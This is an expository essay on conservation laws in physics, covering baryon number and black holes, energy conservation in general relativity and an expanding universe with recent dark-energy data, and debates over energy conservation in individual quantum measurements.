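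The black hole is at first so cold that it emits almost only massless or very light particles. By the time it is hot enough to emit many protons, its mass has fallen to about $10^{10}$ kilograms, enough to make fewer than $10^{37}$ of them. Even if it emitted nothing but protons from then on, nearly all of the original baryon number would be gone.

One way to save the law is to suppose that evaporation stops and leaves a tiny remnant that holds the missing baryon number. *A note on Gauge Theories Coupled to Gravity* explains the difficulty with this. A black hole could swallow baryons without limit while it radiates away the added mass, so there would have to be infinitely many kinds of remnant with about the same mass. But the accepted formula for black-hole entropy implies that a black hole whose horizon has area $A$ has only a finite number of states,

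$$N = e^{A/4\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ is the Planck length, about $1.6\times10^{-35}$ metres.

The argument therefore assumes that baryon number has no detectable effect outside the black hole, that Hawking's calculation holds until the hole is very small, and that the entropy formula correctly counts the hole's states. It also assumes a continuous symmetry, under which the conserved number has no upper limit. *The Absolute Swampland* (2024) notes that the argument doesn't exclude a symmetry whose conserved quantity has only two values. If baryon number could change only by even amounts, a single proton still couldn't decay into lighter particles, although two protons together could turn into them.

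This kind of reasoning also warrants caution, because a very similar argument once persuaded Hawking that black holes destroy information, and most theorists now think they don't. *The Weak Gravity Conjecture* (2022) acknowledges the resemblance. But the case against global symmetries doesn't require information to be lost. *Global symmetry, Euclidean gravity, and the black hole information problem* (2020) derives a contradiction between an exact global symmetry and three assumptions about a black hole that preserves information. All of this remains theory, since nobody has observed an evaporating black hole.

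Electric charge avoids the problem. Its field extends outside the black hole, and the hole can lose charge only by emitting charged particles.

The argument doesn't determine how quickly gravity breaks baryon number. If gravity breaks it through a term of dimension six, with $M$ equal to the Planck mass of $1.2\times10^{19}$ GeV, the earlier formula gives a proton lifetime of about $3\times10^{46}$ years, a trillion times the present limit.

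### Relying on a law that is probably false

Baryon conservation can still support firm conclusions, because experiments put an upper bound on how often it fails. Under Einstein's relation E = mc², for example, a gram of any matter could release up to 90 trillion joules. But if baryon number is conserved, a machine with no supply of antimatter can at most rearrange the protons and neutrons in that matter. Turning a gram of hydrogen into iron releases about 0.8 trillion joules, so conservation lowers the upper limit by a factor of more than 100.

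Rare decays barely affect this figure. The limits on decays into invisible particles are the weakest, at around $10^{30}$ years. Even with a lifetime that short, a tonne of matter would lose only about one proton or neutron a year, equivalent to 0.15 billionths of a joule.

These limits apply to matter under ordinary conditions. Matter could lose baryon number much faster inside a black hole or above $10^{15}$ kelvin. In some grand unified theories, protons would also decay on contact with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical heavy particle with a single magnetic pole. Nobody has found a monopole, made a black hole or heated matter to anything like that temperature, so engineers can ignore all three. A proof that relies on baryon conservation should still include their absence as a premise, which is unnecessary for charge conservation as long as the gauge symmetry of electromagnetism is exact.

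## Energy in an expanding universe

General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, describes gravity as a curvature of space-time whose source is energy and momentum. Its equations have no solution if matter violates a local conservation law for energy and momentum, just as Maxwell's equations have none if charge appears or vanishes. The local law for charge also implies that total charge stays constant, but the local law in general relativity usually doesn't imply the same for total energy. For example, the light left over from the early universe has lost more than 99.9 percent of its energy without passing it to anything else.

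### A local law without a total

The stress-energy tensor $T^{\mu\nu}$ gives the density and flow of energy and momentum at each point of space-time. It covers matter and radiation but not gravity. Each index stands for time or one of the three directions of space, and a repeated index means a sum over all four. The local law is

$$\nabla_\mu T^{\mu\nu} = 0$$

where $\nabla_\mu$ is the covariant derivative, a rate of change that allows for the curvature of space-time. This looks like a continuity equation with no source, but writing out the derivative reveals one. For energy, the law becomes

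$$\partial_\mu\left(\sqrt{-g}\;T^{\mu}{}_{0}\right) = \tfrac12\sqrt{-g}\;T^{\alpha\beta}\,\frac{\partial g_{\alpha\beta}}{\partial t}$$

Here $g_{\alpha\beta}$ is the metric, which converts differences in coordinates into distances and times, and $g$ is its determinant. Apart from an overall sign, the left side is the change in energy density plus the net outflow. The right side is a source term, which is zero if the metric stays the same over time. The metric acts like the spring's stiffness in the earlier example, where the mass gained energy when the stiffness changed.

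Coordinates can disguise a symmetry, so physicists state the condition without them. A space-time has a time symmetry if everything in it can slide towards the future without changing the distance or duration between any two neighbouring events. The arrows along which things slide form a timelike Killing vector field, $K$, which satisfies

$$\nabla_\mu K_\nu + \nabla_\nu K_\mu = 0$$

De Haro (2021), in *Noether's Theorems and Energy in General Relativity*, shows how such a field leads to a conserved total. Define a current $P^\mu = T^{\mu\nu}K_\nu$. Its divergence is

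$$\nabla_\mu P^\mu = \left(\nabla_\mu T^{\mu\nu}\right)K_\nu + T^{\mu\nu}\,\nabla_\mu K_\nu = 0$$

The first term is zero by the local law. The second is zero because $T^{\mu\nu}$ is symmetric and $\nabla_\mu K_\nu$ is antisymmetric. Since $P^\mu$ has only one index, its conservation law is a continuity equation with no source.

An expanding universe like ours has no time symmetry, because the distances between faraway galaxies grow over time. A universe containing only constant dark energy would have one within a limited region. Maudlin and colleagues contrast our universe with flat space-time, which has infinitely many time symmetries, one for each observer moving at constant velocity.

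The universe does have approximate symmetries. Space-time in a laboratory is almost flat, and around the Sun it hardly changes with time. Maudlin and colleagues compare energy conservation to Euclid's geometry, which is never exactly true of real space but is accurate enough for nearly everything people do. Cosmic distances now grow by about 7 parts in 100 billion a year, and objects held together by their own forces, such as the Earth, don't expand with them.

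### Radiation and dark energy

In a universe that is the same everywhere, the energy equation reduces to

$$dE = -p\,dV$$

where $V$ is a volume that grows with the universe, $E$ is the energy of its contents and $p$ is their pressure. Gas in a cylinder follows the same rule when it pushes out a piston, but the piston gains the energy that the gas loses. The expanding universe has no piston, and the pressure is the same on both sides of any imaginary boundary.

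The cosmic background radiation was released when the universe had cooled enough for light to travel freely. Josset, Perez and Sudarsky (2016), in *Dark energy as the weight of violating energy conservation*, put this at a redshift of about 1,100, which means that cosmic distances have since grown by about that factor. The pressure of light is a third of its energy density, so

$$\frac{dE}{E} = -\frac13\,\frac{dV}{V}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E \propto V^{-1/3}$$

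As the universe expands, the number of photons in the cosmic microwave background stays the same, but each photon's energy falls in inverse proportion to its wavelength. The average photon had about 0.7 electronvolts of energy when the radiation was released and has about 0.0006 electronvolts now.

Dark energy is the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. In the simplest account, it is a constant energy density of empty space, about $5.3\times10^{-10}$ joules per cubic metre. By the same equation, a constant density $\rho$ requires a negative pressure, $p=-\rho$. Because the density is constant, the energy in a growing volume rises in proportion to the volume.

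Consider a cube that is one metre wide today and grew with the universe. When the background radiation was released, it was 0.9 millimetres wide. With rounded values and neutrinos left out, its contents are:

| Content of the cube | Energy at release (joules) | Energy today (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Background radiation | $4.6\times10^{-11}$ | $4.2\times10^{-14}$ |
| Matter, ordinary and dark | $2.3\times10^{-10}$ | $2.3\times10^{-10}$ |
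| Dark energy, if its density is constant | $4.0\times10^{-19}$ | $5.3\times10^{-10}$ |
| Total | $2.8\times10^{-10}$ | $7.6\times10^{-10}$ |

The total has nearly tripled, so the energy the radiation lost can't account for the gain in dark energy. Yet every entry obeys the local conservation law, which determines how much each kind of energy changes.

In *Energy Is Not Conserved*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2010) notes that people often object to the growth of dark energy but seldom to the loss of energy from radiation, which is just as much a violation of energy conservation. His evidence for the loss comes from the first three minutes after the Big Bang, when the lightest nuclei formed and almost all the energy was radiation. The speed of the expansion depended on how quickly the radiation's energy density fell, and the predicted amounts of the light elements are correct only if the radiation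 lost energy as the universe expanded.

Maudlin and colleagues argue that asking where the lost energy went wrongly treats energy as a substance. Suppose two icy asteroids of mass $m$ collide at a relative speed $V$ and stick together, and some ice melts. The energy available for melting is $\tfrac14 mV^2$. For an observer moving with either asteroid, all of it came from the other. Neither observer is wrong, so energy has no single true location, even without gravity. But each observer finds the same total energy before and after the collision, whereas in an expanding universe no observer finds a conserved total for matter and radiation.

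### Noether's second theorem

Einstein had wanted to keep total energy conserved by adding an energy of the gravitational field. The status of this law became one of the main questions for Hilbert, Klein and Noether in Göttingen. In a lecture in January 1918, Klein objected that energy conservation in mechanics holds only because bodies obey the equations of motion, whereas Einstein's law seemed to hold as a mathematical identity, however the fields behaved.

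Klein acknowledged that Noether had reached the same result more than a year earlier in an unpublished manuscript. Hilbert went further and said he believed one could prove that general relativity has no proper energy law. Klein replied that he would be very interested in seeing the proof, which Noether supplied that July with her second theorem.

Her first theorem concerns symmetries that depend on a few fixed numbers, such as the length of a time shift. The second concerns symmetries that depend on arbitrary functions, so that the shift can differ from place to place and from moment to moment. Suppose the action of a field $\phi$ stays the same under the change

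$$\delta\phi = \eta\,\xi(x) + \gamma^\mu\,\partial_\mu\xi(x)$$

for every function $\xi(x)$, where $\eta$ and $\gamma^\mu$ may depend on the field. Let $\psi$ again be the Euler-Lagrange expression, which is zero when the field obeys its equation of motion. Choose $\xi$ to be zero at the edges of the region and integrate by parts:

$$\delta S = \int \psi\,\delta\phi\;d^4x = \int \xi\left[\psi\eta - \partial_\mu(\psi\gamma^\mu)\right]d^4x = 0$$

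Since $\xi$ is arbitrary, the bracket must be zero everywhere:

$$\psi\,\eta = \partial_\mu(\psi\,\gamma^\mu)$$

This identity holds even for fields that do not satisfy the equation of motion. With several fields, each side is a sum over them, and each arbitrary function gives one such identity.

The symmetry of general relativity is the freedom to label points with any coordinates. Changing coordinates involves four arbitrary functions, so there are four identities, $\nabla_\mu G^{\mu\nu}=0$, where $G^{\mu\nu}$ describes the curvature. Einstein's equation sets $G^{\mu\nu}$ equal to a constant times $T^{\mu\nu}$, which gives the local energy law, $\nabla_\mu T^{\mu\nu}=0$.

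The theorem also explains Klein's complaint. Whenever a time shift is a special case of such a larger symmetry, the conserved current has the form

$$J^\mu = \psi\gamma^\mu + \partial_\nu U^{\mu\nu}, \qquad U^{\mu\nu} = -U^{\nu\mu}$$

The first term vanishes when the field equations hold. The divergence of the second is zero for any $U$, because swapping the indices of $U$ changes its sign. Noether, following Hilbert, called such a conservation law improper.

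Einstein answered that the field equations were used after all, and De Haro largely agrees, because the current's divergence vanishes only if a certain combination of those equations holds. Electromagnetism supports this reply, since the electric current also equals the divergence of an antisymmetric quantity, the electromagnetic field, yet nobody thinks charge conservation is empty. The important difference is that the electromagnetic field is the same whichever potentials describe it, whereas $U$ in general relativity depends on the choice of coordinates.

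### Pseudotensors

Einstein's gravitational energy, $t^\mu{}_\nu$, absorbs the source term in the energy equation, so that matter and gravity together obey a continuity equation without a source:

$$\partial_\mu\left(\sqrt{-g}\;T^\mu{}_\nu + t^\mu{}_\nu\right) = 0$$

Physicists call $t^\mu{}_\nu$ a pseudotensor because, unlike a tensor, it can be zero at a point in one set of coordinates and nonzero there in another. A suitable choice of coordinates makes it vanish at any chosen point, partly for the same reason that a person in a falling lift feels no gravity. Einstein's formula can also give empty, flat space a nonzero gravitational energy if we use polar coordinates.

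The formula isn't unique either, because adding the divergence of another antisymmetric quantity preserves the continuity equation. De Haro argues that this problem is less serious than it looks, because the choice of formula corresponds to the choice of boundary terms in the action, which determine what is held fixed at the edge of the region. The formula still depends on the coordinates, however. In a 1973 textbook that De Haro quotes, Charles Misner, Kip Thorne and John Wheeler describe people who want a local gravitational energy as "looking for the right answer to the wrong question".

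In 1982 Roger Penrose proposed assigning energy to a closed surface instead of to each point inside it. De Haro favours a later version of this idea, which gives a conserved total if there is a suitable symmetry at the surface, even if there is none inside. *Is energy conserved in general relativity?* (2025) objects that energies defined on surfaces are conserved trivially, as pseudotensors are, whether or not the equations of motion hold.

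### Isolated bodies and the binary pulsar

Total energy can be defined for a body surrounded by space-time that becomes flat far away, because flat space-time has time symmetries. The ADM energy, named after Richard Arnowitt, Stanley Deser and Misner, is calculated from the gravitational field on an ever larger surface around the body, much as Gauss's law gives the charge inside a sphere from the electric field on its surface. Maudlin and colleagues point out that the ADM energy can't be written in any straightforward way as a sum of energy densities over space. The related Bondi energy excludes energy that has already escaped as radiation, including gravitational waves.

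A pair of neutron stars that Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered in 1974 provides evidence that this accounting works. One of the stars is a pulsar, whose regular radio pulses act as a clock. The stars orbit each other every 7.75 hours, and that period shortens by about 76 millionths of a second per year. This rate agrees to within about 0.2 percent with the rate predicted from the energy that gravitational waves should carry away.

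The same energy account covers both the orbit and the waves with great accuracy, even though the pulsar's surroundings become only approximately flat because the universe is expanding. The approximation is therefore clearly good for systems much smaller than the universe. A sceptic can object that physicists could in principle calculate the shrinking orbit from Einstein's equations without assigning any energy to the waves.

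### Three answers to whether energy is conserved

Carroll says that energy is not conserved, because space-time can give energy to matter or absorb it from matter. He accepts that one can instead add a negative gravitational energy that cancels the change, but gives two reasons not to. This energy has no definite density at each point, and telling people about it "just quiets them down" without helping them understand. He thinks the disagreement is about words, since experts agree on the physics.

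The philosopher Carl Hoefer, who defended universal laws against Cartwright, argued in 2000 that general relativity contains no general principle of energy conservation. In his view, gravitational energy is well defined neither at a point nor for the universe as a whole. The total energy defined for an isolated body doesn't rescue the principle, because the definition assumes that the surrounding spacetime is flat, which isn't true for any real body.

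J. Brian Pitts defends energy conservation in general relativity. He accepts that each choice of coordinates, or of a flat background to compare with the curved space-time, gives a different gravitational energy. In *Gauge-Invariant Localization of Infinitely Many Gravitational Energies from All Possible Auxiliary Structures* (2009), he proposes to keep all these energies, since each is conserved and the complete collection doesn't depend on any particular choice. *Progress and Gravity* (2019) gives a motive for this view. Some people have inferred from the supposed lack of conservation laws in general relativity that the theory must be false, or that it leaves room for the soul to move the body. Pitts's interpretation would block both inferences.

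The second inference fails even without Pitts's interpretation, because the local law still forbids a mind from creating energy in a brain. Pitts's view is consistent, but it gives up much of what makes energy conservation useful. Gravitational energy can be negative, so a constant total doesn't limit how much energy matter and radiation can gain. In the growing cube, the combined energy of matter, radiation and dark energy nearly tripled, no matter how many other totals stayed the same. Carroll and Hoefer are right that such a limit requires both the local law and a time symmetry that holds well enough in the region concerned.

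### Proposals that break the local law

All three answers accept the local law. Josset and colleagues consider giving it up. They use unimodular gravity, a variant of general relativity with the equation

$$R_{ab} - \tfrac14 R\,g_{ab} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\left(T_{ab} - \tfrac14 T\,g_{ab}\right)$$

where $R_{ab}$ and $R$ describe curvature, $T$ is the trace of the stress-energy tensor and $G$ is Newton's constant. The action of this theory is symmetric only under changes of coordinates that preserve volume. Noether's second theorem therefore gives a weaker result, and matter can violate the local law as long as the violation is the gradient of some quantity $Q$:

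$$\nabla^b T_{ab} = \nabla_a Q$$

Putting this into the equation and integrating gives Einstein's usual equation with an effective cosmological constant, the term that represents constant dark energy:

$$\Lambda_{\text{eff}} = \Lambda_0 + \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,Q$$

Here $\Lambda_0$ is a constant of integration. Dark energy would then depend partly on the total energy that matter has gained or lost since the early universe.

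Josset and colleagues estimate the size of this effect for two possible causes. In some theories that modify quantum mechanics, matter constantly gains a little energy in proportion to its mass. A gain of about a millionth of a joule per kilogram per year, well within the experimental limits of the time, would change the cosmological constant by as much as its observed value. But the change has the wrong sign. Created energy lowers the constant, so $\Lambda_0$ would have to be larger to compensate.

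The other cause is a possible graininess of space-time that makes photons lose energy. Its contribution to the cosmological constant has the right sign, but if the loss began when the background radiation was released, existing limits allow it to supply only about 1/600 of the observed value. Josset and colleagues suggest that an earlier start could make the contribution much larger.

These proposals resemble the older practice of adding a new form of energy to account for energy that seemed to be missing. Josset and colleagues note that their equation is equivalent to Einstein's with $T_{ab}-Q\,g_{ab}$ as the conserved tensor. A physicist could therefore say either that matter violates the local conservation law or that it exchanges energy with a new form of dark energy, and the predictions would be the same.

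Maudlin and colleagues, including Sudarsky, argue more broadly that quantum measurements generally violate the local law too, so Einstein's equation can't hold exactly. They compare it to the equations for a flowing liquid, which work well until a wave breaks. Their case depends on how quantum measurements work, which physicists still dispute.

### The DESI results

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures how the universe has expanded by mapping millions of galaxies. According to Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, its 2025 results, combined with data on the cosmic background radiation and supernovae, differed from what constant dark energy predicts by 4.2 standard deviations. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports that recalibrating the supernova data lowered the difference to 3.2. Lahav and Shah translate that into odds of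 about five to one that dark energy changes, which is short of the usual standard for a discovery.

Whether dark energy changes over time is still an open question. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports further evidence that it does, from a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

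Even a firm discovery that the density of dark energy changes wouldn't show that the local law fails. Cosmologists describe dark energy by $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If the density is constant, $w$ is exactly −1. If $w$ were −0.8, the density would fall by about 34 percent each time cosmic distances doubled, and this would follow from $dE=-p\,dV$. A new field that changes slowly over time could behave like this without violating the local law.

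Two groups have compared models with a violation directly with the DESI data. Chavarría, Fromenteau and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on unimodular diffusion models with latest observables*, whose authors also include Sudarsky, assume that the density of matter $\rho_m$ changes as

$$\dot\rho_m + 3H\rho_m = -\dot\rho_\Lambda$$

where $H$ is the expansion rate and $\rho_\Lambda$ is the density of dark energy. Without the right side, matter would simply thin out as space grows. They find slight evidence for their model over a constant dark energy, but can't tell whether dark energy has been growing or shrinking. They used the supernova data from before the recalibration.

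Gómez, Palma and Cruz (2026), in *Observational constraints on Diffusion Cosmologies in Unimodular Gravity from DESI DR2*, tested a wider class of models, including some with recalibrated supernovae. Their models fit every combination of data slightly better than the standard model, with about 20 percent of today's dark energy coming from the violation. But by the usual statistical criteria, the improvement is too small to justify the models' three extra adjustable numbers. Even a much better fit would not show that the violation is real, because an exchange of energy between matter and dark energy that obeys the local law could produce the same expansion.

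## Energy in a single quantum measurement

Bothe and Geiger's experiment refuted the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater, in which single atoms break the conservation of energy. But the photons and electrons in that experiment started with nearly definite energies. A particle can also be in a superposition, a combination of states with different energies, and measuring its energy then gives only one of those energies. Physicists disagree about whether such a measurement conserves energy every time or only on average.

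### What the standard law guarantees

If nothing disturbs an isolated system, its state at time $t$ is

$$|\psi(t)\rangle = \sum_n c_n\,e^{-iE_nt/\hbar}\,|E_n\rangle$$

Here $|E_n\rangle$ is the state with definite energy $E_n$, and $|c_n|^2$ is the probability of measuring that energy. The exponential factor always has magnitude 1, so these probabilities never change. An experimenter who prepares many identical systems will therefore find the same spread of energies whether the measurements happen immediately or a year later.

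Suppose that an electron in a trap is in an equal superposition of 1 and 3 electronvolts (eV):

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|1\rangle+|3\rangle\right)$$

Out of 1,000 such electrons, about 500 will turn out to have 1 eV and 500 to have 3 eV. The average is 2 eV, as it was before the measurement. But each electron ends up 1 eV above or below that average, and the standard law doesn't identify anything that lost or gained the difference.

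In *Conservation Laws For Every Quantum Measurement Outcome*, Collins and Popescu (2024) reject the explanation that each electron had one of the two energies all along, which would remove the puzzle. They reject it because of Bell's theorem, which shows that no theory of pre-existing values can match quantum mechanics unless distant particles influence each other.

### Whether the measuring device makes up the difference

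Many physicists would reply that the electron exchanges energy with the measuring device. Real devices often do exchange energy with what they measure, but Collins and Popescu show that an ideal one doesn't need to. Such a device leaves a 1 eV electron at 1 eV and a 3 eV electron at 3 eV, and only its pointer changes:

$$|1\rangle|\text{ready}\rangle\to|1\rangle|\text{reads 1}\rangle,\qquad |3\rangle|\text{ready}\rangle\to|3\rangle|\text{reads 3}\rangle$$

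The device gives up no energy for either starting state. Quantum mechanics is linear, so a superposition of the two starting states leads to the same superposition of the two final states, and the device again gives up no energy.

A defender of the standard law can answer that no energy is missing, because the electron never had a definite energy. *On conservation laws in quantum mechanics* (Aharonov, Popescu and Rohrlich, 2016) describes a thought experiment that makes this answer harder to accept. A photon in a box has no chance of having more than 1 eV, yet it sometimes comes out with 1 billion eV.

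Their example depends on an unusual wave:

$$f(x)=\left(\cos\frac{x}{N}+i\alpha\sin\frac{x}{N}\right)^N$$

The sine and cosine are both combinations of waves with wave numbers $1/N$ and $-1/N$, so multiplying out the bracket gives a sum of ordinary waves with wave numbers between −1 and 1. A photon's energy is proportional to the size of its wave number, so in suitable units the photon has an energy of at most 1. But near $x=0$, the cosine is approximately 1 and the sine is approximately $x/N$, which gives

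$$f(x)\approx\left(1+\frac{i\alpha x}{N}\right)^N\approx e^{i\alpha x}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the wave in the middle of the box looks like that of a photon with more energy than any of the wave's components. This effect, called superoscillation, occurs only where the wave is extremely weak. With $\alpha=2$ and $N=20$, for example, the wave is about a million times as strong at its peak as in the middle, so the photon is about a trillion times as likely to be at the peak.

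A mechanism then briefly opens the middle of the box and inserts a mirror. In the rare cases when the photon comes out, it has about $\alpha$ times its former maximum energy. Aharonov and colleagues argue that the mechanism can't have supplied this energy. If the box had contained a genuine high-energy photon, the mirror would have reflected it without supplying any energy. The two photons' waves differ only in the outer parts of the box, too far away for light to reach the mechanism while the box is open. The mechanism must therefore behave the same way in both cases.

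The standard law still holds, because photons that stay in the box have slightly less energy on average than before. Aharonov and colleagues think it absurd that these photons, which may be in other boxes in other places, should offset the extra energy of the ones that escape.

But the standard law still limits single runs. Suppose a photon comes out with 1 billion eV in one run in a trillion, and the mechanism's own energy can't be negative. After the experiment, there is then at least a one-in-a-trillion chance that the total energy is 1 billion eV or more. The probabilities for the total never change, so this was also true beforehand. The photon started with at most 1 eV, so the mechanism must have had some chance of containing almost 1 billion eV. In general, if an isolated system has no chance of containing more than a certain total energy, no later measurement will show more than that.

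Cameron, Di Colandrea and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Counterfactual Violation of Local Conservation Laws in Quantum Events*, report a laboratory version that uses momentum instead of energy. They sent single photons through an optical vortex, a beam whose phase winds around a dark centre. Near the centre the phase changes so quickly that the wave superoscillates. A tiny mask there let through about one photon in 3,700. The measured average sideways momentum of these photons was larger than the team calculated it could be if the mask had selected the photons with the most momentum.

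This is evidence of a violation only if the mask gives the photons no sideways momentum on average. Cameron and colleagues support that assumption with a simple quantum model of the mask. Their data agree well with ordinary quantum mechanics, so the experiment doesn't contradict the standard law.

### Including the preparer

Popescu and his co-authors have since argued that conservation does hold in each run, if we include whatever put the particle into its superposition. In the electron's case this might be a laser, which they would call the preparer. A laser that gives an electron energy loses the same amount, so the two end up in a joint state:

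$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|\Phi-1\rangle|1\rangle+|\Phi-3\rangle|3\rangle\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the laser's original state, and $\Phi-1$ is the same state with every energy lowered by 1 eV. We assume the electron starts with zero energy. The electron and the laser are now entangled, meaning neither has a complete state of its own. If a measurement finds the electron at 3 eV, the laser is left in the state $\Phi-3$, and its average energy is exactly 3 eV lower than at the start.

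This entanglement can be too weak to notice. If the laser's own energy has a spread of 100 eV, the states $\Phi-1$ and $\Phi-3$ overlap by about 99.995 percent, and the electron behaves almost exactly as if it were in a superposition by itself. Collins and Popescu worked out the case of angular momentum for a particle on a circle, and also showed that whatever prepared the preparer doesn't have to be included.

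The photon in the box needs a stranger explanation, which *Conservation laws and the foundations of quantum mechanics* (Aharonov, Popescu and Rohrlich, 2024) gives for a version with angular momentum. The prepared particle has at most $N$ units but is sometimes measured to have about $\alpha N$. In those runs the preparer has lost $\alpha N$ units, more than the particle could have received during preparation. The preparation and the later measurement each seem to violate conservation, but the two violations cancel. Nobody can detect the first one when it happens, because the runs to count are known only after the later measurement.

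Gillis (2018), in *Interaction-Induced Wave Function Collapse Respects Conservation Laws*, had already proposed that earlier entanglement with larger systems makes up the difference.

Collins, Moreira Ferrera and colleagues (2026), in *Networks of quantum reference frames and the nature of conserved quantities*, found that this account becomes more complicated with two preparers. Each preparer starts with an equal chance of having 0 or 1 unit of angular momentum, and each prepares one particle. The particles then interact in a way that conserves their total. Suppose a measurement finds one unit in one particle and none in the other. The preparers' combined angular momentum should then have its original probabilities, shifted down by one unit. The state that Collins and colleagues calculate gives something else:

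| Result | Share of these runs | Preparers at −1 | Preparers at 0 | Preparers at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for either result | | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| The unit is in the second particle | 37.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The unit is in the first particle | 62.5% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Averaging the last two rows, weighted by their shares, gives the expected probabilities, so the usual statistical law still holds. Collins and colleagues recover conservation for each result by also including the earlier system that aligned the two preparers with each other. This weakens the claim that one preparer is always enough.

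Okon, Sudarsky and Wiedemann (2026), in *Conservation in Every Quantum Measurement Outcome?*, raise the more basic objection that the laser has no definite energy before or after the measurement, so it can't have lost a definite 3 eV. Only the probabilities of its possible energies have shifted. Popescu and his co-authors argue that every superposition needs a preparer, because a position on a circle has meaning only relative to some other object. Okon and colleagues disagree. They reply that by the same reasoning Newton's mechanics couldn't describe a universe with a single particle, or with any finite number of them.

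While the laser and the electron interact, the total energy also includes an interaction energy that belongs to neither, so adding up their separate energies isn't enough to prove that energy is conserved.

Okon and colleagues seem right that this isn't conservation in the classical sense. But where the preparer argument works, it establishes something stronger than the usual law, because the probabilities balance separately for each measurement result.

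### Energy in many worlds

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. One branch contains an electron with 1 eV and another an electron with 3 eV. Weighted by their probabilities, the branches still average 2 eV, so the energy of the universe as a whole never changes. Sean Carroll's blog post *Energy Conservation and Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics* uses this to answer the complaint that new worlds would need new energy.

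But an observer sees only one branch. Carroll and Jackie Lodman argued in 2021 that observers should therefore be able to measure violations of energy conservation, and proposed a test. A particle sits in a magnetic field with its spin in a superposition of pointing along the field and against it. For an electron in a 10-tesla field, these two states differ in energy by about 0.001 eV. A second particle flies past outside the field, and the magnetic interaction entangles the two spins. When the second particle is far away, an experimenter measures its spin, which reveals the energy of the first. Carroll and Lodman claim that the second particle's own energy hardly changes, so it can't account for the difference.

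In *Comment on Energy Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics*, Summhammer (2022) objects that the original paper neglected the trapped particle's effect on the motion of the passing one. If the passing particle flips the trapped one, the passing particle's speed must change by enough to balance the energy, however strong the field is.

That is correct for flips, but the proposed test doesn't need a flip. A strong field prevents the trapped particle from flipping, but the direction of its spin can still affect the spin of the passing particle. The measurement then selects one of the two energies in the superposition, just as it does for the electron in the trap. Summhammer argues that the laws don't change with time, but this guarantees only that the probabilities of the possible total energies stay the same.

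The test is also limited because showing that energy changed in a single run requires knowing the total energy at the start, and measuring that energy precisely would destroy the superposition. Maudlin and colleagues agree that energy conservation fails within a branch, but find no inconsistency in this. Popescu and his co-authors would look for the missing energy in the device that prepared the trapped particle.

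### Collapse theories and spontaneous heating

Collapse theories predict a violation of energy conservation that would show up even in the average. They modify quantum mechanics by adding random events that shrink spread-out wave functions. These events almost never affect a single particle, but a large object contains so many particles that it settles into one place almost at once, which would explain why nobody sees a table in two places.

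By the uncertainty principle, a particle with a narrower wave function has a wider range of momenta, and so more kinetic energy on average. Matter should therefore slowly warm up. In the best-known theory, continuous spontaneous localization, the heating power per kilogram is

$$\frac{P}{M}=\frac{3\hbar^2}{4m^2}\,\frac{\lambda}{r_C^2}$$

where $m$ is the mass of a proton, $\lambda$ is the collapse rate and $r_C$ is the distance over which collapse acts. GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber originally suggested a rate of about $10^{-16}$ per second and a distance of $10^{-7}$ metres. With these values, a kilogram of matter would gain about a billionth of a joule per year.

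The same random jolts would make charged particles emit X-rays, which are easier to detect than the slight heating. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) looked for these X-rays using a detector with 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon under an Italian mountain. They found no significant excess, and concluded with 90 percent confidence that $\lambda/r_C^2$ is less than 0.003 per second per square metre. This limit is about 135 times stricter than the previous best, from the Majorana Demonstrator. The values originally proposed for $\lambda$ and $r_C$ give 0.01, so the experiment excludes them for the first time.

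With the new limit, the heating formula gives at most about 0.3 billionths of a joule per kilogram per year. That is several thousand times too little for the effect on dark energy that Josset and colleagues considered. Aprile and colleagues also tightened the limit by a factor of about five on a rival theory that links collapse to gravity.

These figures assume that the random jolts contain all frequencies equally. If the jolts had no frequencies as high as those of X-rays, they wouldn't make matter emit X-rays, and the limit wouldn't apply. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) notes that if the frequencies stop at around $10^{11}$ hertz, even measurements of heat in solids hardly constrain the theory. It proposes a test with two cold, electrically charged nanospheres, which could become entangled only if the jolts are weak enough.

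### A limit on what any device can measure

Conservation laws also restrict measurement. Eugene Wigner discovered an example in 1952, and Huzihiro Araki and Mutsuo Yanase generalised it in 1960. By their theorem, a device can measure a quantity exactly and repeatably, so that a second measurement would give the same result, only if the quantity is compatible with every conserved quantity whose total is the sum of the particle's and the device's amounts. Two quantities are compatible if their operators commute, meaning that the order in which they act makes no difference.

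Wigner's example was the spin of a particle along the $x$ axis, which is not compatible with angular momentum along the $z$ axis. Call the two spin states $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$. An exact and repeatable device would leave each one alone and move its pointer from $R$ to $A_+$ or $A_-$:

$$|+\rangle|R\rangle\to|+\rangle|A_+\rangle,\qquad|-\rangle|R\rangle\to|-\rangle|A_-\rangle$$

The total angular momentum along $z$ is $J=s_z+L_z$, the particle's part plus the device's. If the law holds for every starting state, then $\langle a|J|b\rangle$ must be the same before and after for any two states $a$ and $b$. Take the two states above. The term with $L_z$ vanishes because $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ don't overlap, and $\langle+|s_z|-\rangle$ is $\hbar/2$. This gives

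$$\frac{\hbar}{2}=\frac{\hbar}{2}\,\langle A_+|A_-\rangle$$

The overlap of the two pointer states must therefore be 1, so they are the same state. If a device obeys the conservation law and measures perfectly in this way, its pointer cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

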